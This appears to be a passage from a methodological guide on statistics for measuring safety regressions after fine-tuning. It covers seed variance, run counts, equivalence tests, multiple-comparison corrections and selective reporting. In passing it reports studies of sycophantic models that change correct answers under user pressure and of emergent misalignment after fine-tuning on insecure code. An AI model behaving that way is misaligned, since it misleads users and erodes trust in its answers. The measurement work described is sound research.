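In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model with six seeds and measured how unevenly it transcribed different groups of speakers. When they rebalanced their accent test and enlarged it from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the interval that reflects the choice of recordings became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

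### Comparing with a fixed original checkpoint

The original checkpoint is a single fixed model, so it contributes no seed variance. The first term becomes V_seed/S instead of 2V_seed/S.

In the 440-prompt example, the 95% interval for the 2.95-point drop was 0.5 to 5.4 points for that one fine-tuned model. A claim about the recipe also has to include variation between seeds. If the seed standard deviation is 2 points, the standard error rises from 1.26 to 2.36 points and the interval widens to −1.7 to 7.6 points, so the same data no longer show that the recipe usually lowers refusals.

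In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) used direct preference optimisation to train Gemma-4-12B-it on 465 pairs of answers, with five seeds. Labels based on written rules decided which answer in each pair the model should prefer. On 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the trained models' refusal rate was 4.37 points lower than the original model's (interval 3.98 to 4.75). Lyu and Rahmani treated the original model's refusal rate as a constant.

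That interval accounts only for variation between seeds. When Lyu and Rahmani also accounted for the choice of prompts, it widened to between 3.28 and 5.46 points. A claim about new prompts should use the wider interval, because more runs don't reduce V_cp/N.

The choice of test items can add a lot of uncertainty. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two kinds of small agent to find an object on a grid and tested them on 64 maps. Estimating the gap between them to within 5 points would take 21 seeds if the estimate only had to hold for those maps, but 178 if it had to hold for maps in general. For the general estimate, testing on more maps would help much more than the 157 extra training runs.

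### Run counts for a t-test

A t-test divides the difference between two average scores by a standard error estimated from the spread between runs. Since a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread, the threshold for significance is higher than the usual 1.96. It is 2.31 with five runs per condition and 4.30 with two. For 80% power, the number of runs per condition is roughly

S = 15.7σ²/δ² + 1

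Here δ is the true difference and σ is the standard deviation of the runs' measured scores on a shared set of prompts. This σ already includes seed-by-prompt and response noise. The extra run allows for uncertainty in the estimate of σ.

| True difference | Runs per condition, σ = 2 points | Runs per condition, σ = 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 8 | 29 |
| 2 points | 17 | 64 |
| 1 point | 64 | 252 |

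The earlier measurements of refusal rates suggested a standard deviation of about 2 points. With that much variation, the chance of detecting a three-point difference is 15% with two runs per condition, 29% with three and 55% with five. In the 440-prompt example, the treated model refused 0.9 points less often than the control, and detecting a true difference that small would take about 77 runs per condition.

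Comparing a recipe with the original checkpoint takes fewer training runs. If the team knows the original's refusal rate on the benchmark precisely, it needs six runs to detect a three-point drop, instead of 16 across two conditions. But the result measures the effect of the whole recipe, not of the dataset alone.

A standard deviation of 4 points is plausible. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Across three seeds, the model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on their accuracy test, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The largest effect they had wanted to interpret was 6.3 points. Detecting it with 90% power would have taken about 11 runs per condition, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40, both of which were beyond their budget.

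### Tests with three or four runs

A permutation test avoids the t-test's assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. Its p-value is the share of all possible ways of dividing the scores between the two conditions that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per condition, there are 20 ways to divide the six scores. The most extreme split and its mirror image both count, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

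All three treated runs could therefore be less safe than all three control runs without the difference being statistically significant. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports such a result in an experiment unrelated to safety. The scores of its two methods did not overlap on any measure, yet every p-value was exactly 0.10. With four runs per condition, the lowest possible p-value is 0.029.

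If the team matches runs in pairs that share a seed, the equivalent test flips the sign of each pair's difference. Five pairs give 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six pairs, it is 0.031. A t-test can give a lower p-value with fewer runs, but it assumes normally distributed data, and three or four scores are too few to check that.

### A seed budget for single runs

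Many published comparisons have only one run per condition. If the standard deviation across seeds (σ) is known from other experiments, two such runs must differ by more than 1.96 × √2 × σ = 2.77σ to exceed ordinary seed variation. This is 5.5 points when σ is 2 points and 11.1 points when σ is 4.

Ginjala and colleagues used this rule to set a seed budget for fairness studies. One of their measures is the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among groups of speakers. For ethnicity, two single runs had to differ by 0.77 on this ratio to count as different. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 would take five seeds per condition for ethnicity and 94 for accents.

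They describe these figures as accurate only to an order of magnitude, since six runs give a rough estimate of σ. They also found that the number of seeds needed in one experiment is a poor guide to the number needed in another. When they fine-tuned on 960 hours of speech instead of 460, the number needed for ethnicity fell from five to one. One seed is enough only if σ is already known, because the spread can't be estimated from a single run.

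Across the six seeds, error on the ordinary validation recordings, which were similar to the training data, varied by 0.04 percentage points, while error on a more varied public collection varied by 8.57 points. A safety team could similarly miss a loss of safety if it accepted a run because its task accuracy looked normal.

### Showing that safety was preserved

A non-significant result doesn't show that fine-tuning preserved safety. With two runs per condition and a σ of 2 points, a test would miss a real three-point loss 85% of the time. As with single models, researchers can claim no important change only if the confidence interval lies inside a margin they chose in advance.

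Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, worked out how many runs this takes. Their model has two levels:

measured score = method average + seed effect + test-item noise

A larger test set reduces only the item noise, while more runs reduce both. If the two methods are truly equal, the number of runs per method needed for an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level is approximately

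S = 17.1σ²/m²

where m is the margin. Knopov and Shvai add a correction for small samples. For a refusal rate with σ at 2 points, this gives nine runs per condition for a margin of three points and about 70 for a margin of one.

They checked the corrected formula on 270 combinations of settings, with 2,000 simulated experiments for each. When the recommended number of runs was at least five and the predicted power was at least 20%, the prediction was within 2.5 percentage points of the simulated power. They advise against relying on the formula below five runs. They also tested it on 1,000 real training runs of a small image classifier, whose scores were far from normally distributed, with the worst run 8 points below the median. The formula's error was larger on these runs but stayed within about 5 points.

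Their main example is an earlier study by Knopov that compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs each. The score was AUROC, which measures how well the model distinguishes familiar images from unfamiliar ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The averages were 0.702 and 0.708, a difference smaller than the chosen margin of 0.01. But the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, so the results did not show that the methods were equivalent.

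With two runs per method and this much spread between runs, the study had only about a 3% chance of passing the test, even if the methods were identical. An 80% chance would take 12 runs per method if the methods were identical, and about 42 if the true difference were as large as the observed one.

### The danger of a small pilot

The figure of 12 is uncertain because it depends on a spread estimated from only four runs. If the scores are normally distributed and equally variable for both methods, the 95% interval for the required number of runs is 4 to about 430. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend a pilot of four to six runs per method before the main experiment.

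Even a pilot of five runs per method often leads to an experiment that is too small. A simulation with the 1,000 image classifiers tested the whole procedure, in which the pilot results go into the formula and the formula gives the number of new runs. The target was 80% power, but the experiments reached 66% with one margin and 60% with a tighter one. The formula gave too few runs for two-thirds of the pilots.

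The achieved power was too low because a small sample underestimates the variance more often than it overestimates it, and because ten pilot runs will usually include none of the worst 5%. The remedy is to plan with the upper 80% confidence limit for the variance instead of the estimate. With five runs per method, this means multiplying the pilot variance by about 1.7. This raised the achieved power to 80% and 78% but required about 50% more runs. If a pilot gives a σ of 2 points, the adjustment raises the number of runs needed to detect a three-point difference from 8 to 13.

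Using a standard deviation between runs (σ) from another benchmark is even riskier. Knopov and Shvai examined 25 language models that shared one recipe, and σ was 0.2 points on one language task and 6.1 on another.

An average can also hide occasional failures. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs scored about 76, and the third scored almost 8 points lower. If a recipe produces an unsafe model 5% of the time, there is a 77% chance that five runs will all produce safe models. Five safe runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. A team that expects to retrain regularly should look at its worst run as well as the average, and test every model before release.

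### When matching seeds helps

If runs in two conditions share seeds, the team can analyse the differences within pairs. The variance of such a difference is

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is the correlation between the two conditions' scores across seeds. Matching helps if a seed that makes one model refuse more also makes its partner refuse more.

The results of Lyu and Rahmani show how unreliable this can be. They compared their rule-based labels with those from a language-model judge and with an earlier version of their own labels. The first column of figures in the table gives the standard deviation that unrelated runs would give, calculated from the spread within each condition.

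| Comparison | If runs were unrelated | Matched runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, harmless prompts | 0.55 points | 0.34 points |
| Judge labels, toxic prompts | 0.28 points | 0.28 points |
| Earlier labels, harmless prompts | 0.71 points | 0.94 points |

Matching helped in the first comparison, made no difference in the second and made the third less precise. Most of the lost precision in the third came from a single seed, so five pairs are too few to tell whether the negative correlation between runs with the same seed was real. Knopov and Shvai also found negative correlations in two comparisons of image classifiers. Matching would have raised the number of runs needed per method from 14 to 18 in one and from 10 to 14 in the other.

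A paired t-test also has a higher critical value because it estimates the spread from S differences instead of 2S scores. Pairing therefore gives a narrower interval only if the correlation between paired scores exceeds about 0.3 with five seeds, or about 0.6 with three. Sharing seeds takes no extra compute, but the team should choose between the paired and unpaired analysis before it sees the results.

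Lyu and Rahmani's effects on harmless prompts were large enough to be clear despite these differences in precision. The models trained with rule-based labels refused 5.11 points fewer harmless prompts than those trained with judge labels (interval 4.69 to 5.53), and 2.99 points fewer than those trained with the earlier labels (1.82 to 4.15). Five seeds were enough because the seed standard deviation was well below 1 point in every condition. On toxic prompts, the rule-based labels raised refusals by 0.24 points in both comparisons, and both intervals included zero. Lyu and Rahmani don't call the labels equivalent on toxic prompts because they had set no equivalence margin, although both intervals would have fitted well within a one-point margin.

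The seed intervals also left out an important source of variation, the choice of training examples. Dropping 22 of the 465 training pairs and retraining increased the difference between the rule-based and earlier labels from 2.99 to 4.14 points. The new interval, 3.89 to 4.39, doesn't contain the first estimate. Running more seeds on one training set would not have revealed this variation.

### Splitting a fixed budget

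Suppose one training run costs as much as C test responses, and the team collects one response per prompt. For a claim about the benchmark's own population of runs, with the prompts held fixed, the most efficient number of prompts per run is

N = √[C × (V_sp + V_r) / V_seed]

With the variances from the earlier table and a training run that costs as much as 5,000 responses, N is about 610. The exact number hardly matters, since 440 prompts would give almost the same precision for the same budget. The rest of the budget should go to more runs. If a run costs as much as 50,000 responses, N rises to about 1,900. A claim about new prompts needs more prompts than the formula gives, because the formula leaves out V_cp.

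The best split between training runs and repeat tests also depends on how the team scores each run. In Reveron-Fonseca's experiment, detecting a 5-point gap in success rate took 43 seeds with one test per agent and still took 36 with three, because most of the variation came from training. Reveron-Fonseca also scored each agent pass or fail on whether it had learned the task. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that passed took 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the same difference in success rate. Three tests per agent reduced the 93 to 46, because most of the variation in the pass-or-fail scores was test noise.

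A safety team would usually need far fewer training runs if it compared the runs' refusal rates instead of labelling each run "safe" or "unsafe" and comparing the counts.

### If the model is too expensive to retrain

Training a very large model eight times per condition may be impractical, and repeated runs are rare even at moderate sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that pretraining comparisons at 1 to 8 billion parameters seldom repeat runs with independent seeds, although its own main comparisons used three seeds at up to 3.1 billion parameters.

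Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so compute is often a weaker objection to repeated runs in studies of safety regressions. Van der Weijden and colleagues completed about 1,094 combinations of model, task, preference and seed in 518 GPU-hours on consumer graphics cards, using models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each combination took less than half a GPU-hour on average, including data generation and testing.

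When the model of interest is too large to fine-tune repeatedly, a team can repeat the experiment on smaller ones. This provides good evidence about the smaller models and a rough idea of the seed variance to expect in the large one. Running more seeds on the small models can't establish whether the effect also holds for the large model, which is a question of external validity.

A team can also design its runs so that each contributes to a shared comparison. Most of the differences that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured came from single runs and were smaller than the 7.7-point range between their seeds. One effect, of 6.9 points, was also smaller than that range, but they estimated it from 15 separately trained models, some with a second phase of training and some without, and a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.0008.

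König and colleagues discuss a way to learn about causes from a single run, in which researchers treat some units within the run and compare their outcomes with those of untreated units. For safety training, the units might be topics, and researchers would include refusal examples for a random half of them. The method assumes that treating one unit doesn't affect another, which is doubtful when all the units share weights. A model that learns to refuse requests about fraud may also refuse more requests about harassment, even if harassment is an untreated topic, and the comparison would then understate the effect of the examples.

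Alternatively, a team with one run can report only that fine-tuning on a dataset produced a model whose refusal rate on harmful requests is about three percentage points lower than the original's, without claiming that another run would produce the same drop.

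## Multiple comparisons and selective reporting

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and a safety regression experiment usually involves more than one test. Suppose a team evaluates a fine-tuned model on four benchmarks, with two judges, at two temperatures and after each of five epochs. That makes 80 comparisons with the original checkpoint, and looking at separate harm categories or training a second seed would add more. If none of the 80 differences were real, the team should still expect about four significant results. Comparing models with each other adds tests even faster. K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out, so twelve models form 66 pairs.

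Choices made in the analysis can also change a study's findings. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside software that adds steps such as splitting up the task. The analysis plan lists 29 choices that could have affected the results. Varying three of them gave 18 versions of the main analysis, and varying nine gave 384. Searching for refusal keywords instead of using a judge model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

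### Forty-four topics with ten prompts each

SORRY-Bench makes it easy to test which of its 44 topics a model handles less safely after fine-tuning. If the 44 tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90%. Xie and colleagues also rewrote every prompt in 20 ways, including slang, misspellings and other languages. Testing each topic in each version, including the original, would take 924 tests and, at the same rate, produce about 46 false positives on average.

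The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 44 topics, the threshold is 0.0011. But each topic has only ten prompts, and even if the model refused all ten before fine-tuning and none afterwards, McNemar's test would give

p = 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.002

No topic could ever pass, however badly the model had deteriorated.

The exact McNemar test is much stricter than 5% on ten prompts, so the 90% figure doesn't apply to it either. A result needs at least six flips to reach even the uncorrected threshold. If about 7% of prompts flip, as in the 440-prompt example, a topic would have six or more flips only about once in 50,000 tests. Testing topic by topic would therefore produce almost no false alarms, but it would miss nearly every real drop.

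Arawjo recommends a less strict version for small samples, the mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives p = 0.001 for ten flips out of ten, which just passes the corrected threshold, but nine out of nine would still fail. Solving the problem requires more prompts. If 2% of prompts flip in the other direction, a team would need about 84 prompts per topic, or 3,700 in total, to have 80% power to detect a 20-point drop in one topic after the correction. Domingues and colleagues had only 14 to 32 test items for each kind of misbehaviour, so they used the average across behaviours as their main result.

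### Three corrections, step by step

When a team tests five harm categories, the Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of at least one false positive across the five tests. Holm's method limits the same rate but can find more real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

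| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With Bonferroni, every p-value faces the same threshold, 0.05/5, and only the smallest passes.

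Holm's method first compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5. If it passes, four tests remain, so the threshold for the next smallest is 0.05/4, then 0.05/3, and so on. The team stops at the first failure. Here 0.012 passes and 0.032 fails, so two results are significant.

Benjamini–Hochberg starts from the largest p-value and compares each one with a threshold equal to its rank, counting from the smallest, times 0.05/5. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is 0.035, at rank 4. The team declares it and every smaller p-value significant, including 0.032, which is above its own threshold.

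Software often reports adjusted p-values instead, which the team compares directly with 0.05. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gives the Benjamini–Hochberg version for M tests:

q₍ᵢ₎ = min over j ≥ i of p₍ⱼ₎ × M / j

The third p-value gives 0.032 × 5/3 = 0.053, but the fourth gives 0.035 × 5/4 = 0.044, so both have an adjusted value of 0.044. A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many repeated experiments. It doesn't guarantee that 95% of any particular list of significant results is correct, and if no effect is real, every result on the list is false.

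Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusions considerably when samples are small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the language model Minerva-7B in twelve categories, most with ten prompts. Four categories had p-values below 0.05, but only two remained significant after Holm's correction. Copyright awareness did not, even though its average score was about three times as far from zero as the score for either of those two. Its scores varied so much between prompts that its p-value was 0.018, above the corrected threshold of 0.005.

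Holm's method never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni, though it often yields only a few more. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), 1,798 of 2,496 tests were significant without correction, 1,400 with Holm and 1,347 with Bonferroni.

Arawjo compared eleven approaches to multiple comparisons, including no correction, in simulations with 3 to 20 models or prompts. The table shows results for six of them on yes-or-no scores, averaged over tests with 15 to 1,000 items. Power here means the chance that the truly best model or prompt differs significantly from every other.

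| Method | At least one false positive | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% |

The methods that control the family-wise error rate differ by less than two percentage points in power, so a team would usually gain more power by adding prompts than by choosing a better correction. Benjamini–Hochberg has the highest power but doesn't control the family-wise error rate when some of the effects are real.

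For test sets of 30 items or more, Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf, which resamples the data to measure how strongly the statistical tests are related. Shaffer's method is safer for smaller test sets, or if any model has fewer than five instances of the rarer outcome. Refusal test sets often have counts this low, since a model that refuses 95% of 80 prompts complies with only four. Shaffer's method has more power than Holm's for comparing pairs of models because, if models A and B differ, model C can't be equal to both. Harm categories have no such relationship, so for them the two methods are the same.

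### Which tests belong together

Every correction depends on which tests the team counts as one family. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applied Holm's method to five benchmarks separately for each of three models. This limits the chance of any false positive to 5% per model, but across all three it could be about 14%. The choice hardly matters there, because 13 of the 15 comparisons were significant. In closer cases, a team can report results for more than one family. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports Holm-corrected results both for all 40 tests and for the 28 planned in advance.

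In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) trained small models to stop agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. In the main experiment, the share of answers the model changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%. They treated all 166 tests in the paper as one family and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a false discovery rate of 0.05. After correction, 77 tests remained significant, all with p-values of 0.0228 or less, which is below the rank-77 threshold of 77 × 0.05/166 = 0.0232.

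A larger family of tests can make a weak result either more or less likely to count as significant. A p-value of 0.022 was significant here because so many of the other improvements were clear. In a family of only three tests, it would not have been significant if the other two p-values had been above 0.05. A team could therefore make a doubtful result significant by adding tests with obvious effects, which is a good reason to define the family in advance.

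The correction does not address other weaknesses. All 166 tests could detect only improvement, so when one alternative training reward increased sycophancy by 11 points and another by 24, neither change could count as significant. A study of safety regressions would need tests that can detect harm. One of the significant improvements came from a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer every time, so it never changed its answer under pressure. Mytsyk and colleagues flag this result. They trained each configuration only once, so the p-values don't account for variation between training seeds.

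*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that adjusting a p-value doesn't change what the test measures. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), for example, 16 of 18 planned comparisons passed a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0028, but the tests treated three runs of the same scenario as independent. When the analysis used only one run per scenario, 13 of the 16 remained significant.

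### Matching the correction to the decision

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) works out the error rates of release decisions at Spotify. Its main lesson is that the right correction depends on the decision rule. A safety team could use either of two rules that need opposite treatment.

Suppose the team releases a model only if all 11 harm categories pass a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that any drop is smaller than a chosen margin. This rule needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If one category has deteriorated by more than the margin, the model can be released only if that category passes by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

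A safe model has to pass all 11 tests, one per category. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance of passing all of them is only 9%. Schultzberg and colleagues divide the acceptable risk of wrongly rejecting a good product among the tests. If the total risk is 20%, each test needs about 98% power. With a margin of three percentage points and 2% of prompts flipping in each direction, this takes about 620 prompts per category, compared with 275 for 80% power.

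Suppose a team releases a fine-tuned model unless some safety category shows a significant drop. With 11 independent tests at the 5% level, false alarms would block a harmless fine-tune 43% of the time. A Bonferroni or Holm correction reduces the false alarms but makes it easier for a harmful model to pass.

Holm's method is a good default for confirmatory claims, such as "this dataset weakens refusals about fraud and malware", because readers will take each result as established. Bonferroni has slightly less statistical power, but its confidence intervals are easier to calculate and explain. Benjamini–Hochberg suits exploratory scans, where the team wants a list of possible problems to follow up and can tolerate a few false positives. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that an uncorrected scan of 60 tests would produce about three false positives even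 if there were no real effects.

### How correction can hide a regression

There is a good case for leaving an exploratory scan uncorrected, because a false alarm leads to another round of testing, whereas a missed regression may reach users. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate on one topic from 95% to 85%, and the team has 100 prompts on that topic. An uncorrected test has 79% power to detect the drop, but a Bonferroni correction for 44 topics reduces the power to 32%.

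Correcting for multiple comparisons also gives developers an incentive to add harmless benchmarks, since each one lowers the significance threshold for all the others and could make a real regression non-significant. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* warns against treating its results that were non-significant after correction as evidence of no effect.

Testing only the average score avoids multiple comparisons but can miss important changes in individual categories. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) analysed 235 models fine-tuned on harmless conversations, using the 11 harm categories from Qi and colleagues' benchmark. The average safety score fell by 2.6 points, which was not significant, but five categories changed significantly. Four of those five got worse, including fraud and child abuse content.

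Taraghi and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to pairwise comparisons, such as those between training methods, but acknowledge that their many tests may still have inflated the family-wise error rate. Chance alone would produce, on average, about 0.5 significant categories out of 11, so finding five strongly suggests that something changed. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the tests share the same models and the same baseline scores, which come from one response to each of 30 prompts per category. If an original model happened to do well on child abuse content, every model fine-tuned from it would seem to have deteriorated in that category.

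Testing many categories without correcting for multiple comparisons is reasonable if the team reports how many tests it ran and treats the results as leads. It becomes misleading when the team publishes the result for the worst category as though it were the only one tested.

### Selection without a formal test

Selective reporting can happen without p-values. Suppose there is no real change in the 440-prompt example, but 3.5% of prompts flip in each direction at random. If flips are equally likely in each of the 44 topics, there is a 79% chance that at least one topic shows a drop of 20 points or more. Someone reading the table could easily pick out that topic and think of a reason for the drop.

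Selecting among training runs has the same effect. The worst of five normally distributed scores is on average about 1.2 standard deviations worse than the mean. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2 points, a team that reports only the worst of five runs will exaggerate the typical loss of safety by about 2.3 points on average. With 20 runs, the exaggeration is about 3.7 points. A developer who reports only the best of five runs understates the loss by about 2.3 points, so a developer and a critic could publish figures almost five points apart from the same five models.

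Picking the worst checkpoint also exaggerates the safety loss, but usually by less, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other. Comparing the worst treated run with the average control is also unfair. A team that wants to compare worst cases should train the same number of runs in each condition and compare the worst of each.

The worst run can still be worth reporting, because a recipe that occasionally produces an unsafe model is dangerous. Researchers should state how many runs they chose from and test that model again on new prompts. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points across seeds and 1.5 points from test noise, which gives a combined standard deviation of 2.5 points. The worst of five runs would then look 2.9 points worse than average, but only about 1.9 points of that would remain in the second test, because the rest came from bad luck with the prompts or responses.

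### Eight questions or forty-eight

The choice of test questions can matter more than the choice of seed. For example, Betley and colleagues found misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Betley and colleagues picked the eight after seeing results, for "showcasing interesting behavior".

The 20% rate may be accurate for those eight questions, but the pre-registered set gives a better estimate for questions in general. Its 6% rate is still well above the near-zero rates of the original model and the secure-code control, so the selection doesn't account for emergent misalignment. But it makes the problem look more than three times as common.

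Later studies have often reused the eight questions. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, used them to test models fine-tuned on harmless data about aesthetic and scatological preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% were misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that Kaczér and colleagues found after training on insecure code. These results don't have the same selection bias, because the questions were fixed in advance. However, they still come from only eight questions, chosen because another model had given striking answers to them.

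The rates also depend on which answers the researchers count. Each model gave 1,200 responses, but only 918 from the first and 1,039 from the second were coherent. If the rates were calculated over all responses, they would be 4.5% and 3.9%. Two studies can therefore report different rates for the same behaviour if only one excludes incoherent answers.

### Deciding in advance

The most effective remedy is to choose one primary outcome before seeing any results. For example, a team could choose the difference in refusal rate between the treated and control models on one benchmark, measured after the final epoch with a specified judge and temperature. A single planned test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The team can still report every other result, labelled as exploratory.

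The primary outcome should measure something specific. Gringras estimated the reliability of a combined score from four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, and advised against using such a score alone to decide on a release. Averaging over models can also hide changes in opposite directions. When software split up the task and removed the answer options, Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on a sycophancy benchmark and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher.

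A dated, written plan makes it harder to change the outcome measure later. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) provides a template in which researchers also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. Running another version of an experiment takes little effort, and without this disclosure readers would never know about the versions that failed. Plans can change for good reasons. After registering a study, Gringras discovered that one set of questions didn't measure a safety property, added a sycophancy benchmark in a registered addendum, and reported the original questions separately.

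Researchers could also run the experiment before writing the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) rules this out by committing to an analysis of models that don't exist yet. It tested 14 available models, registered the full protocol, and waited for new releases. The confirmatory test used the first eligible model, and exploratory tests used five later ones. A team that studies fine-tuning could similarly register its analysis before training the final set of seeds.

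A team can explore freely and still confirm what it finds if it uses new prompts for the confirmation. It could scan the 44 topics with the original 440 prompts, choose the three that look worst, and write new prompts for those. With only three confirmatory tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.017 instead of 0.0011. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% then takes about 136 new prompts per topic, or about 850 prompts in total including the scan. Testing all 44 topics with the same power would take about 9,600. However, the scan may miss a topic with a true ten-point drop, because such a topic loses only one refusal in ten on average.

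Partial pooling is an alternative that produces an estimate for every topic. It moves each topic's measured drop towards the overall average, and moves it further when the topic has less data:

estimate = overall drop + w × (topic's drop − overall drop), with w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true drops across topics, and s is the standard error of the topic's measured drop. In the 440-prompt example, s is about 8.4 points for a topic with ten prompts. If τ is 4 points, w is 0.19, and the estimate for a topic with a measured drop of 30 points is about 8 points. If the topic had 100 prompts, the same measured drop would give an estimate of about 22 points.

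These estimates are usually more accurate on average than the raw ones, and they exaggerate the drop in the worst topic much less. But the method assumes that the topics are broadly alike. If fine-tuning had destroyed the model's refusals about one topic and left the other 43 intact, partial pooling would pull that topic's estimate towards the average and make the damage look much milder than it was. A team that sees a drop of 30 points in a dangerous topic should therefore write more prompts about it, whatever the pooled estimate is.
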